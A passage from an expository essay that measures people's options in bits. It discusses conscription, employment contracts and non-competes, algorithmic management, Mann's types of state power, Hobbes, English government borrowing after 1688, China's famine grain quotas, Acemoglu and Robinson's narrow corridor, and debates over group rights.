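| Who conscripts | General A's control, in bits | General B's control, in bits | Each young person in A | Each young person in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.32 | 0.32 | 3 | 3 |
| Only A | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

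Each general gains by conscripting, whether or not the other does. His control rises from 0.32 bits to 0.62 if the other side doesn't conscript, and from 0.11 to 0.32 if it does. When both conscript, each general has the same 0.32 bits as when neither did, but the young people on both sides have lost their choice of occupation. A treaty against conscription would restore that choice, but each general would have a reason to break it in secret.

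Rivals inside a state can have a similar effect. Downes suggests that the Mahdi's successor repressed other tribes because they threatened his hold on power. Lyall replies that rulers often create such threats by imposing an ethnic hierarchy, and that some share power with rivals instead of repressing them.

Competition between armies favours restrictions only where they help to win wars, and it can favour discretion for the same reason. After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena, Prussian reformers began the work that led to mission command, because officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. The same rivalry led Prussia to make military service compulsory for all young men in 1814, so they had less choice about whether to fight even though officers eventually gained more discretion.

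## Employees: control handed over by contract

An employee takes orders because she agreed to in exchange for pay, and she can usually quit, whereas a Prussian conscript had no say in whether to serve. Her pay may also give her more options outside work than she gives up on the job, so a firm could control its members during working hours and still leave each of them with more options overall.

### What an employee agrees to

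In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, the economist Herbert Simon (1951) distinguished two kinds of contract. In a sales contract, a worker promises a particular service at a particular price. In an employment contract, she lets the employer decide later what she will do, within a range that both accept in advance, usually called her zone of acceptance.

For example, a shopkeeper wants an assistant for a day but doesn't yet know whether he will need her to serve customers or unpack deliveries. The two are equally likely. The task he turns out to need is worth $100 to him and the other $40, while serving costs her $20 of effort and unpacking costs her $24. Under a contract for serving alone, her work is worth $70 to him on average and costs her $20, which leaves $50 for them to share. If he can choose the task on the day, her work is worth $100 to him and costs her $22 on average,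 which leaves $78.

But the second task might instead be mending the roof, which frightens her so much that she would need $90 to make up for doing it. He would still order it whenever he needed it, because her wage is already fixed. They would have only $100 − $55 = $45 to share, so they do better to leave the roof out of the contract. It makes sense for her to hand over choices that matter more to him than to her.

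Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that an employer has no more authority over an employee than a shopper has over a grocer, since each can only take his business elsewhere. Baudry and Tinel (2004), in *Authority inside the firm*, set out two replies. Oliver Hart pointed out that an independent contractor who loses a customer keeps her tools, whereas an employee leaves with only her skills. Scott Masten found that the law also treats the two relationships differently. A customer can control only the result, but an employer can also direct how the work is done, and may be able to recover damages from a disloyal employee. Baudry and Tinel conclude that an employer's authority comes in degrees.

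An employee may still have more freedom in her work than a contractor. The philosopher David Owens (2026), in *Authority and Agreement*, gives the example of a factory farmer whose contract specifies exactly what to produce, how and when. A farm employee whose boss lets her organise her own day has more discretion, but only as long as the boss allows it. Her empowerment therefore depends on what we assume the boss will do, just as a prisoner's in Cohen's locked room depended on what we assumed the other nine would do.

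### Where pooled control goes

Firms also take over control from people who supply money. The sociologist James Coleman analysed this exchange in *Loss of Power* (1973). He distinguished between the right to benefit from a resource and the right to decide how to use it. People who invest in an organisation, or join one, give up some of their right to decide in order to gain more benefits. Coleman proposed ways to calculate how much power they lose.

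In a small fishing port, nine fishermen each own a boat and choose every morning between two fishing grounds, so each has 1 bit of control over where his boat goes. They sell the boats and buy a trawler that catches more than all nine boats did. Each morning they vote on which ground to send it to. If the other eight vote at random, one man's vote decides the outcome only when they split four to four, which happens 27% of the time. He then has 0.055 bits of control over where the trawler goes.

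The owners tire of voting and hire a skipper. He now has the whole bit of control over the daily destination, and the owners have none until they meet to replace him or change his instructions. The crew, who own no part of the trawler, have handed him control over their labour in exchange for wages. Owners and crew may all earn more than before, but neither group decides where the trawler fishes.

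The skipper's control belongs to his post and will pass to his successor when he retires. In *Power and the Structure of Society* (1974), Coleman emphasised this difference between an organisation and the people who fill its positions. People can regain some power, for instance by selling their shares or leaving the crew. But a deckhand who leaves loses her whole income, while the trawler loses one crew member. In *The Asymmetric Society*, Coleman described a growing imbalance of this kind between individuals and the corporate bodies they deal with every day.

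### When the working week pays off

Whether an employee gains or loses options by taking a job depends on how far ahead we count. Suppose she is awake for sixteen hours a day and works from nine to five, Monday to Friday. Without a job, she could do any of four things each hour, which is 2 bits. At work, her employer chooses everything she does, so she has 0 bits. But her pay lets her do any of sixteen things in each free hour, which is 4 bits. If her choice in one hour doesn't limit her choices in the next, we can add up the bits across hours.

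| Hours counted from 9 a.m. on Monday | Without the job, in bits | With the job, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Until noon | 6 | 0 |
| Until 5 p.m. | 16 | 0 |
| Until she goes to bed at 1 a.m. | 32 | 32 |
| Until she goes to bed on Sunday | 224 | 288 |

The employee loses control during the working day, has made up the loss by bedtime, and has a net gain by the end of the week. If we started counting at five o'clock on Monday, she would have a net gain from the first hour.

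The result also depends on which outcomes count and what the job is compared with. If we counted only what the firm produces, she would have no options at any horizon, no matter how she spent her weekends. The table compares the job with having no work. A self-employed plumber who earned the same for the same hours would have the same 4 bits in the evening and some choice during the day.

### Whether tighter control helps the organisation

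An employer who takes over so many decisions doesn't necessarily make better use of them. As with the captain at the river, obedience makes execution reliable but may waste what people on the spot know.

Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat tested this in a field experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, published in 2021. The 600 officials in the experiment bought routine supplies, such as stationery, for public offices. Government accountants normally check these purchases to stop officials from wasting or stealing money. The experimenters let some officials spend more freely without prior approval and limited the paperwork the accountants could demand. They offered others bonuses for getting good value.

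Greater autonomy lowered prices by 9% without lowering quality, so the same budget could buy about 10% more. Prices fell more where the accountants tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall but helped where accountants caused few delays, presumably because officials there could act on the incentive.

The rules had therefore moved discretion from the officials to the accountants, who could decide when anyone got paid. Returning some of it to the officials helped because many accountants used it badly. The experiment covered everyday goods whose prices are fairly easy to compare, so giving officials the same freedom might do more harm with a large construction contract, where they could gain far more from a bribe.

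In a larger-scale test, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021), in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, examined whether private firms that had given local plant managers more power coped better with the 2008 financial crisis. A crisis might favour central control, since local managers may resist closing projects or dismissing staff. But it also makes conditions change faster, which makes local knowledge more valuable. In 1921, one senior manager at the chemical company DuPont proposed appointing a "dictator" to deal with a slump, while another wanted to give each division more freedom, and the company chose to decentralise.

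The researchers had interviewed plant managers in ten countries in 2006, before the crisis. They asked how much each manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on new products, marketing and hiring. In industries whose exports then fell, sales dropped by 8.2% a year in the more decentralised firms and 11.8% in the more centralised ones. Where exports held up, there was almost no difference. A separate sample of American plants showed a similar gap.

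Firms had chosen their own structures, so something else about the decentralised firms might have protected them. But Aghion and colleagues found no comparable gap before the crisis, and the later gap closed after about five years. The advantage also held between plants of the same firm, and was greatest in industries where the range of products changed rapidly during the shock. They don't argue that decentralisation is always best.

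Both studies measured performance, not how many outcomes an organisation could bring about. They also include little about ordinary employees. A plant manager who can hire staff without asking headquarters has gained discretion, but the people she hires may have no more of it than before.

### Leaving for a competitor

An employee who dislikes her orders may be able to leave for another job. Her exit option is her practical ability to leave without losing more than she can bear, which can be much more limited than her legal right to resign. A non-compete agreement, for example, limits this option by having her promise not to join or start a competing firm after she leaves.

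If four other local firms could use an employee's skills, she can stay or move to any of them, which gives her five options, or log2 5 = 2.32 bits. If three of the four compete with her employer, a non-compete agreement leaves her with two options, or 1 bit. She might get training in return, because a firm may be more willing to train someone who can't take the training to a rival, just as lenders were more willing to lend to a firm that couldn't disappear with the money.

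In 2008, Oregon made most new noncompete agreements unenforceable for hourly-paid workers. In *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, Lipsitz and Starr (2022) compared Oregon with states whose laws had not changed and found that hourly wages rose by 2% to 3% on average. On ProMarket, a blog about competition, they add that the increase reached 6% after five years and that hourly workers changed jobs 12% to 18% more often. Hourly workers' hours did not fall, so their earnings rose too.

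Only about 14% of hourly workers sign non-competes. If the whole gain had gone to them, their wages would have risen by 14% to 21%, but some of it probably went to other workers because employers had to compete harder for staff.

Some other event in Oregon could have raised wages at the same time. But wages rose most in jobs where non-competes were common, and employers began moving people onto salaries just high enough to exempt them from the ban, which would make sense if they wanted to keep using non-competes. The law also made employers give two weeks' notice of an agreement and pay workers for the period it covered, so the results reflect these requirements as well as the ban.

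*The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility* (Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz, 2025) examines changes in every American state's non-compete law between 1991 and 2014. Moving from fairly weak to fairly strict enforcement lowered average earnings by about 2%. When one state made non-competes easier to enforce, earnings also fell for people just across the border, whose own law had not changed. Non-competes can therefore harm workers who never signed one.

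Johnson and colleagues also tested how enforcing non-competes lowers pay. A worker's current wage usually reflects the best job market since she joined her employer, because when workers are scarce she gets outside offers that she can accept or use to ask for a raise. They found this pattern only where non-competes were relatively hard to enforce. Where enforcement was strict, her pay depended on the job market when she was hired.

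Other evidence is more mixed. Johnson and colleagues note that a ban on non-competes for low-wage workers in Austria had limited effects on earnings. Potter and colleagues studied American work histories and found that signing a non-compete was associated with slower wage growth over four years for less educated workers but faster growth for more educated ones. Workers with valuable skills to learn may well gain from promising not to join a rival, but a sandwich maker on the minimum wage probably doesn't, because the employer has few secrets to protect.

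### Whether a right to quit is enough

In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that a right to quit doesn't make an employer's authority harmless. She described many American workplaces as governments in which the governed have no vote, and pointed out that employers can often dismiss people for what they do in their own time. She compared the reply that workers are free to leave to denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. Leaving may cost a worker her income, and her next employer is likely to claim much the same powers.

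The earlier calculation depends heavily on how much power the employer has over the employee's free time. If the employer's rules ruled out half of the sixteen things she could do in each free hour, her total for the week would fall from 288 bits to 216, which is less than the 224 bits she would have with no job.

Defenders of the market reply that employers must compete for staff, so a firm that forbids its employees to express political views has to pay them enough to accept the rule or lose them to a firm without one. In the best case, each worker gives up only what she values less than the extra pay, as the shopkeeper's assistant did when she kept the roof out of her contract.

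This reply holds only to the extent that workers can leave their employer. Competition raised workers' pay more in states that made it easier for them to change jobs. In Oregon, wages rose when non-competes became unenforceable, which suggests that employers had not been paying workers enough for signing them. Lipsitz and Starr note that low-wage workers negotiate over these agreements less than 5% of the time and may be unable to afford a lawyer to explain them.

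Even when many employers compete for a worker, she can get only the terms that at least one of them is willing to grant. If ten firms want to hire her, she has log2 10 = 3.32 bits of choice over whom to work for. But if all ten reserve the right to dismiss her for her opinions, she has to accept that risk unless she can work for herself.

Owens adds that some people object to taking orders even when they could resign. Someone who accepts a job has said she is willing to obey, and an employer could fairly feel misled if she had always meant to leave at the first order she disliked. Managers also tend to give orders only as a last resort. They explain why a task needs doing and ask for help, and the employee agrees partly because she knows an order could follow. An observer who counted orders would therefore underestimate a manager's authority.

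### Software that assigns and checks the work

An employer's right to direct how someone works is of limited use if nobody can see how she works. Owens remarks that constantly monitoring reluctant employees would often cost too much, which is one reason firms rely on people feeling obliged to do as they are told. Software can make monitoring much cheaper. Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign tasks, track how people do them, or rate their work.

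Anna Milanez, Annikka Lemmens and Carla Ruggiu surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries for the 2025 OECD report *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*. About 90% of the American firms used at least one algorithmic management tool, compared with 40% of the Japanese firms. Managers often thought the tools improved their decisions, but some worried that it was unclear who was accountable for the results, that the tools' logic was hard to follow, or that the tools did too little to protect workers' health. Because the respondents were managers, the survey is better evidence of how widely firms use these tools than of how much discretion workers have lost.

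An employee's loss of options could be large. A driver with eight parcels can deliver them in 40,320 different orders, which gives her 15.3 bits of choice over her route. If an app sets each stop and the van can't be driven to any other, she has no choice. If the app only suggests a route but reports every departure from it, she still has all 15.3 bits on the day. But if drivers who often depart from the route get fewer shifts the following month, she may stop departing from it, and her effective empowerment would then fall towards zero.

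The firm gains from fixing a driver's route only if the software chooses better than she does. The software may have better traffic information, but she may know that a bakery's loading bay is blocked until ten. An employer who records every departure from the route could also learn from the good ones and give the driver more freedom.

The effect on managers could also go either way. Headquarters has less reason to leave decisions to a plant manager if it has the same information she does. But Aghion and colleagues cite research from the early 2000s which found that firms with more information technology tended to be more decentralised. The technology in those studies mostly gave people better information to act on, whereas an app that sets a driver's next stop leaves her little to decide.

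## Citizens: power over people and power through them

A driver whose app leaves her nothing to decide can look for another employer, but a citizen who wants to leave a government she dislikes would have to give up her home and perhaps her language, and some governments have shot people who tried to leave. Yet a well-run state also lets people do things that are very hard to do without a government, such as lend money to a stranger and expect it back. A state can be strong in several ways, and only some of them reduce its citizens' options.

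### Two distinctions about power

Suppose ten farmers drain a marsh that none of them could drain alone. Like the people carrying the piano, they have gained collective power, which can be over nature, as here, or over third parties. If one farmer then makes the other nine pay to use the new land, he has distributive power, which one party holds over another. The encyclopedia entry *collective and distributive power* traces this distinction to a 1960 essay by Talcott Parsons, and Michael Mann took it up in *The Sources of Social Power* (1986). The two kinds often grow together because someone has to direct the digging, and that person is well placed to claim the best land.

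*The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) draws a different distinction, which applies only to states. Despotic power is the range of actions rulers can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out decisions throughout its territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any subject, but he had trouble reaching one who lived far away. A modern democratic government can't execute its critics at will, but it can tax people's income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

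Infrastructural power isn't the same as collective power. Officials can use a good land register to settle disputes between farmers or to find farms to confiscate. Despotic power also isn't always used at subjects' expense, since a despot may order a canal that waters everybody's fields.

Despotic power affects a state's command empowerment by giving rulers more decisions to choose from, and infrastructural power affects it by making each decision more likely to take effect. Suppose a despotic ruler can choose among sixteen policies, while a ruler who must negotiate can choose among four. Suppose also that an order takes effect 25% of the time in a state with little infrastructure and 90% of the time in one with a lot, and that failed orders all look alike. These assumptions give the following figures for Mann's four types of state.

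| Type of state | Mann's examples | Policies open to rulers | Orders that take effect | Command empowerment, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal | Medieval Europe | 4 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Imperial | Rome, Assyria | 16 | 25% | 1.0 |
| Bureaucratic | Capitalist democracies | 4 | 90% | 1.8 |
| Authoritarian | Nazi Germany, Soviet Union | 16 | 90% | 3.6 |

The authoritarian state scores far higher, but only because the example assumes that despotism does not make its orders less reliable. If only 45% of its orders took effect, it would have the same 1.8 bits as the bureaucratic state. Mann thinks despotism probably did reduce reliability. He writes that neither Nazi Germany nor the Soviet Union mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as Britain did, although British rulers had much less despotic power. He makes this point in passing and gives no figures.

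In the bureaucratic state, voters and organised interests also have much of the control, because they shape the decisions that officials carry out. But Mann warns that such a state is still strong against individuals and weak minorities. For example, a government that can't defy its voters may still be able to ruin a family by mistakenly stopping its benefits.

### Hobbes's argument for obedience

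The best-known argument that subjects gain from submitting to a ruler is in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), written during the English Civil War. Hobbes starts with people who have no government and may do whatever they think will keep them alive. They are equal enough that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help. Since nobody can be sure that others will hold back, each has a reason to attack first. People therefore don't plant, build or trade much, and Hobbes says there is "no place for industry, because the fruit thereof is uncertain".

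They would all do better if they all stopped, but nobody can rely on an agreement to stop unless someone enforces it. Hobbes concludes that each should give up the right to govern himself, provided the others do the same, and authorise a sovereign to keep the peace. Subjects can then safely do whatever the sovereign's laws don't forbid.

Suppose a farmer without a government can choose among sixteen plans for the year, half of which involve robbing his neighbours. Other people's attacks ruin three plans in four, and every ruined plan leaves him with the same bare field. Sixteen plans give him 4 bits of choice, but only a quarter succeed, so he has 4 × 0.25 = 1 bit of empowerment. Now suppose a sovereign bans robbery. The farmer has only eight plans left, or 3 bits of choice, but if nine in ten now succeed, he has 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 bits of empowerment. He gains for the same reason as the warehouse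 workers who kept their corridor clear.

The argument also needs the premise that the sovereign will threaten subjects less than they threatened each other. If the sovereign's soldiers seize so many crops that fewer than a third of the farmer's lawful plans succeed, the farmer has less than 1 bit and was better off before. John Locke made this objection in 1689, when he compared Hobbes's subjects to people who protect themselves from polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions.

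Hobbes replied that a ruler can't be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak, so he has a reason to protect them. He also thought civil war is far worse than anything a ruler does. But in Hobbes's theory, the sovereign promises his subjects nothing, and they have no right to judge or replace him. They can rely only on his interest in their prosperity, and he may set that interest aside when he needs money quickly.

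### Lending to a king

A ruler whom nobody can compel has trouble making credible promises, because Hobbes's remark that "covenants, without the sword, are but words" applies to him too. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) examines what this meant for English kings who wanted to borrow.

A king who owes £100,000 can simply keep it. He may still repay in order to be able to borrow again. Suppose that good credit is worth £20,000 a year to him, and that his chance of still being on the throne a year later is always δ. Repaying is then worth

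£20,000 × δ / (1 − δ)

With δ at 90%, his future credit is worth £180,000, so he repays. If a dangerous war cuts δ to 70%, that credit is worth only about £47,000, so he keeps the money. Lenders who foresee this will refuse him just when he most needs a loan. North and Weingast point out that rulers had a long history of defaulting under the strain of major wars.

The Stuart kings gave lenders reason to refuse. In 1617 James I raised about £100,000 in London through a forced one-year loan at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest but kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, unilaterally cut the rate to 8%, and repaid the lenders only in 1628. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

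The Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary and gave Parliament much more control over the Crown. The king now needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan, and many of its members came from the class that lent the money. Parliament assigned particular taxes to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694 it founded the Bank of England to manage a large loan, and the Bank couldn't lend the Crown more without Parliament's consent. Judges became independent of the king, which made it harder for him to break an agreement.

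North and Weingast's figures show how much more the government could then borrow.

| Year | Government spending | Government debt | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.8 million | £1.0 million | 6–30% on short loans |
| 1695 | £6.2 million | £8.4 million | 8–14% on long loans of 1693–94 |
| 1697 | £7.9 million | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £6.0 million | £54.0 million | 5% in 1721 |
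| 1740 | £6.2 million | £47.4 million | 3% in 1739 |

The debt rose from 2% or 3% of national income to about 40% in nine years, and it paid for much of a war against France. The kings had lost the options of defaulting and forcing people to lend, but the state had gained the option of fighting a much larger war. Similarly, the firm attracted lenders once it could no longer disappear with their money.

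The interest rates are weaker evidence than the amounts. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British rates stayed high and unstable for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and political instability. British rates moved with Dutch rates, which suggests that lenders were responding to conditions across Europe as well as to Parliament. Britain also paid rates at least as high as those of European states that protected property less well. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that financial markets don't reward institutional reforms like Britain's in the short run.

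If Sussman and Yafeh are right, peace may explain much of the later fall in rates that North and Weingast credited to the constitution. The growth in lending is harder to explain without the constitution. War gave the government a reason to borrow, but it doesn't explain why investors trusted the government enough to take up the whole of the Bank's first loan within two weeks. Sussman and Yafeh also report that Britain had less debt per head than Holland until about 1780. That doesn't count against North and Weingast's theory, because Holland was a republic in which merchants had long had a large share of power. But less limited states also borrowed cheaply, which shows that a ruler can reassure lenders in other ways.

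The bargain also excluded most of the king's subjects. Few could vote, but the taxes that paid the lenders included duties on everyday goods. The state's new collective power in war therefore depended partly on distributive power over taxpayers who had no say in how Parliament used it.

### Quotas set before the harvest

At the end of the 1950s, the Chinese government had enough control over the countryside to take grain from almost every village, and doing so helped cause the deadliest famine in history. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died from 1959 to 1961, most of them in the villages that grew the food.

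The harvest had failed, but not badly enough to explain this. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) calculates that output per head fell by 15% in 1959. After the state had taken its share, the villages still had about 2,330 calories per person per day. The paper estimates that people needed about 800 to stay alive and 1,870 for heavy work and healthy growth. The countryside as a whole had almost three times as much food as it needed for survival, so some places must have had far less than others.

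Poor land does not explain why some places had less food. During the famine, more people died in provinces that grew more grain per head, whereas in ordinary years death rates had no clear relationship to how much grain a province grew per head.

Meng and colleagues attribute this to how the government set its quotas. Officials fixed each region's quota before the harvest, usually based on crops from at least two years earlier, and didn't lower it if the harvest fell short. They aimed to take everything beyond what villagers needed for food and seed, so productive regions had to hand over a larger share. In the paper's example, two rural regions and a city each need 100 tons of food.

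| Tons of food | Region A | Region B | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 | 0 |
| Fixed quota | −106 | −29 | +134 |
| Left to eat after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 | 134 |
| Harvest 20% smaller | 200 | 136 | 0 |
| Left to eat after the smaller harvest | 94 | 107 | 134 |

Region A grows the most and is the only one to go hungry. The smaller harvest would still have given each region and the city 112 tons if officials had adjusted the quotas.

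Chinese officials often misreported harvests in these years, so Meng and colleagues estimated output from weather, land and population instead. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors by year of birth in 511 counties, and found fewer survivors born during the famine in counties where conditions suited grain. Their best estimate is that the rigid quotas account for 32% to 43% of the deaths. Other causes may explain the rest, including the policies of the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialisation. But those policies don't explain the geographical pattern, because the more productive provinces seem, if anything, to have pursued them less zealously.

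One reason for ignoring local reports was that village leaders sometimes hid grain to keep it and sometimes exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. A fixed quota gave them less reason to do either. But the quota, like the colonel's order to cross by the bridge, couldn't reflect what people on the spot knew.

The government had also damaged its own sources of information. A political purge in 1957 sent many officials away for "re-education", which left fewer statisticians to estimate the 1959 harvest. Mao and his followers distrusted reports of poor crops. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of a possible famine, but the leadership didn't reduce that year's quotas.

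Fear can destroy a lot of information even if most reports stay true. Suppose one village in five has a bad harvest. If every village reports honestly, each report carries 0.72 bits of information about the harvest. If half of the villages with bad harvests report good ones, 90% of all reports are still accurate, but each carries only 0.27 bits. If every village reports a good harvest, the reports carry no information, and the government can't tell where to send relief, however many lorries it has.

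Villagers had few ways to make up for the government's mistakes. The state had banned private grain stores and private trade, and stopped peasants from moving away. They ate in communal kitchens, which sometimes served generous meals until the food ran out. From the summer of 1960, officials let households store and cook their own food again, allowed small plots of sweet potatoes, and sometimes overlooked illegal trade. Meng and colleagues report that these concessions helped keep people alive until the next harvest.

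By then the quotas had reduced what the state itself could take. Output fell again in 1960 because hungry people were too weak to work properly and had eaten the seed. The government used up 30 million tons of reserves, and China went from exporting grain to importing it. As in the earlier village example, officials had taken so much one year that they had fewer options the next.

Because this study compares places under one government, we can't use it to estimate how many people would have died if the same harvest had failed in a country with free newspapers. A rigid quota would do harm anywhere, but this government made its quotas much harder to correct by punishing bad news and banning private trade.

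### The narrow corridor

Mann's bureaucratic state combines strong infrastructure with citizens who can restrain their rulers. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that the two occur together because each strengthens the other. When officials learn to tax more people, those people have more reason to organise, and once organised they can demand more from the state and keep it in check. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. The corridor is the narrow range in which neither side is strong enough to dominate the other.

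Acemoglu and Robinson later formalised this argument in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (2022). In their model, an elite invests in the state's capacity and society invests in its ability to organise. The two then compete over who sets policy, and luck affects who wins. Each side needs fewer resources to add capacity once its existing capacity passes a certain threshold.

A simple contest shows why balance encourages investment. Suppose the elite wins if its strength plus a random number between −10 and +10 exceeds society's strength. When the two sides are equally strong, one more point of strength raises the elite's chance of winning by 5 percentage points. When the elite is 20 points ahead, it is certain to win with or without another point, so it has less reason to improve the state. Society also has little reason to build its strength when it is that far behind.

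In the model, a dominant elite produces a despotic state in the long run, a dominant society produces a weak one, and evenly matched sides produce what Acemoglu and Robinson call an inclusive state, which ends up with the most capacity. The same shock can therefore have opposite effects on different states. A war that strengthens the centre may bring a weak state into the corridor but push an inclusive one out of it into despotism.

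Acemoglu and Robinson's historical examples are Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro. Prussia and Switzerland inherited similar institutions from the Holy Roman Empire, but Prussia became despotic and Switzerland inclusive. Montenegro had mountains and clans, as Switzerland did, but hardly built a state before the twentieth century. These comparisons illustrate the theory better than they test it. The ranking of countries by state capacity also depends on which capacities count. Acemoglu and Robinson judge that Prussia had less state capacity than Switzerland, but Prussia could field armies that Switzerland could not.

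*Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive* (Dixit, 2021), a review of the book, objects that "state" and "society" are each too broad, and that the book should deal with examples that don't fit its thesis. The first objection matters a great deal for a theory about citizens' options. The landowners and merchants in Parliament after 1688 were part of society when they restrained the king, but they also governed people who had no vote. A society can be strong because one class or caste is well organised, and members of the others may then have as little control as they would under a despot.

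South Korea illustrates Dixit's second objection. Its military-backed rulers built an effective state from the 1960s, and competitive democracy came only in the late 1980s. Political scientists such as Samuel Huntington would expect a strong state to come before democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson reject this as a general rule, because in their model an elite that gets too far ahead of society stops building the state. They could reply that Korean students and trade unions were strong enough to keep the country near the corridor. But unless someone can measure the balance between state and society beforehand, the theory can explain either outcome after the event.

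### What rulers can take and what citizens must give

A state can exercise some powers only by suppressing its citizens. If people can vote, publish and leave, rulers can't stay in office against most people's wishes or take food they need to survive. Suppression can also supply labour and goods that officials can easily see and count, such as soldiers in a line, earth from a canal or sacks of grain. It works less well when good work depends on judgement that nobody can check, as the loss of initiative in Soviet divisions suggests.

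Other powers depend on things that citizens can hold back without anyone noticing, such as savings, honest reports and new ideas. The four forced loans that the Crown raised between 1604 and 1625 brought in between £60,000 and £116,000 each, while the Bank of England's first loan, which was voluntary, brought in £1.2 million. The country was richer by then, but nowhere near ten times richer. Because lenders could refuse, the government also had a reason to keep its promises.

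Taxation and public health fall between these cases. A state may have to compel each person to pay taxes or stay in quarantine, for the same reason that the warehouse rule might need enforcing. But it can do so without silencing citizens as a group. Citizens who can change a tax law lose less to it than subjects who can't, and they are better placed to notice when officials misuse the money.

The tools states use to control people can also make those people more capable. Mann's example is writing, which officials in Mesopotamia first used to record who owned what and who owed what to the community. It later helped rulers govern empires. By about 1000 BC, simpler alphabets had spread among traders and village priests, whose power came to rival that of the empires. Techniques can also spread from companies to states, as when Soviet planners adopted accounting and surveillance methods that Western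 companies had pioneered.

Rulers have so far needed capable citizens for much of this work, though AI may reduce that need. Even where the need remains, it protects only the people whose cooperation rulers need. An eighteenth-century British government had much more reason to keep its promises to bondholders than to consult the labourers whose beer it taxed.

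## Whose options matter: persons, communities and humanity

After 1688 the British state gained the option of fighting much larger wars. Few people would call that good in itself. They would first ask who was safer as a result, who paid the taxes and who died. Measuring the state's empowerment can't answer those questions, because 2 bits of empowerment count the same whether a government uses them to choose an enemy or a labourer uses them to choose where to live. We also have to decide whether a group's options have any value apart from what they do for people.

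### Why only persons might count

In *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights*, the philosopher Michael Hartney (1991) examined claims that nations and linguistic minorities hold rights as groups. He defended value individualism, the view that only the lives of individual human beings have value in themselves. A group has no life apart from its members' lives, so its value must come from what it contributes to theirs. If that is right, a group's power also matters only for what it does for individuals.

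Suppose a charity exists only to help the veterans of one war. Its board can choose among eight ways to invest its money, which gives it 3 bits of command empowerment. When the last veteran dies, the board can still make the same eight choices. Most people would see no loss in closing the charity then if its staff found better jobs and its money went to a hospital. But if a group's options mattered in themselves, closing it would still be a loss.

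Languages are a harder case. Hartney discusses an example from Michael McDonald, in which the children of a linguistic minority would do better by assimilating than by keeping their mother tongue, but the language might then die out. Hartney asks whether McDonald thinks the linguistic community has an interest beyond those of all its members, or only that some members' interests conflict with those of the members as a whole. He also warns against comparing the end of a group to a person's death. A group can end because its members die or leave it, and a language can disappear without harm to any of its speakers.

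Miodrag Jovanović disagrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes his view, value collectivism, under which some groups have value that doesn't depend on what they do for their members. He applies it to nations and to ethnic, linguistic and religious groups, but not to companies or trade unions. Seymour (2004) also argues in *Collective Rights in Multination States* that defenders of national rights should give up ethical individualism.

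Value collectivism explains why the loss of a language can seem sad even if its last speakers were content to change. But it also allows the language's own value to outweigh the interests of the children who would have to keep it alive. Newman (2013) objects that we can defend group rights without value collectivism, and that relying on it may make those rights harder to establish in practice.

### Goods that people can only share

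Groups may be more than tools, even if they matter only because of individuals. Hartney distinguishes his view from what Joseph Raz calls moral individualism, which holds that collective goods can be valuable only as a means to something else. Raz rejects moral individualism. When friends have dinner together, their company is part of what makes the evening good, not just a means to a pleasant evening that a pill might provide instead. The evening is still good for the friends, not for the group as a separate being.

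A singer in a choir of forty has almost no control over whether the choir performs well, so joining it may hardly raise her empowerment. But singing in a choir may be what she values most, and she can't do it alone. A count of options that lists only what each person could do separately would leave it out.

Raz also shows how a group can have a right that rests entirely on its members' interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a city where traffic endangers pedestrians, and where safe walkways would cost $1 million and be worth $50 to each pedestrian. One pedestrian couldn't reasonably demand the walkways, but together they would be worth $1.5 million to 30,000 pedestrians, which may be enough to give the city a duty to build them. The pedestrians would then have a right as a group that none of them has individually.

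Hartney thought value individualism ruled out moral rights for groups. It counts against rights that a group holds as a separate being, but not against rights that people hold jointly. Raz's account has a weakness, though, because it makes the strength of a right depend on how many people share it. A minority of 300 may need its language as much as a minority of 300,000 does, but on this account it would have a much weaker claim to schools that teach in that language.

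### Groups that can decide but can't suffer

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right, with beliefs and aims that can differ from those of their members. Suppose a council of three will build a bridge only if the town needs it and can afford it.

| Councillor | Does the town need it? | Can the town afford it? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
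| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. To act rationally, the council must either build a bridge that only one councillor wants or deny something that most councillors believe. So the council's view can't always match the majority's on every point.

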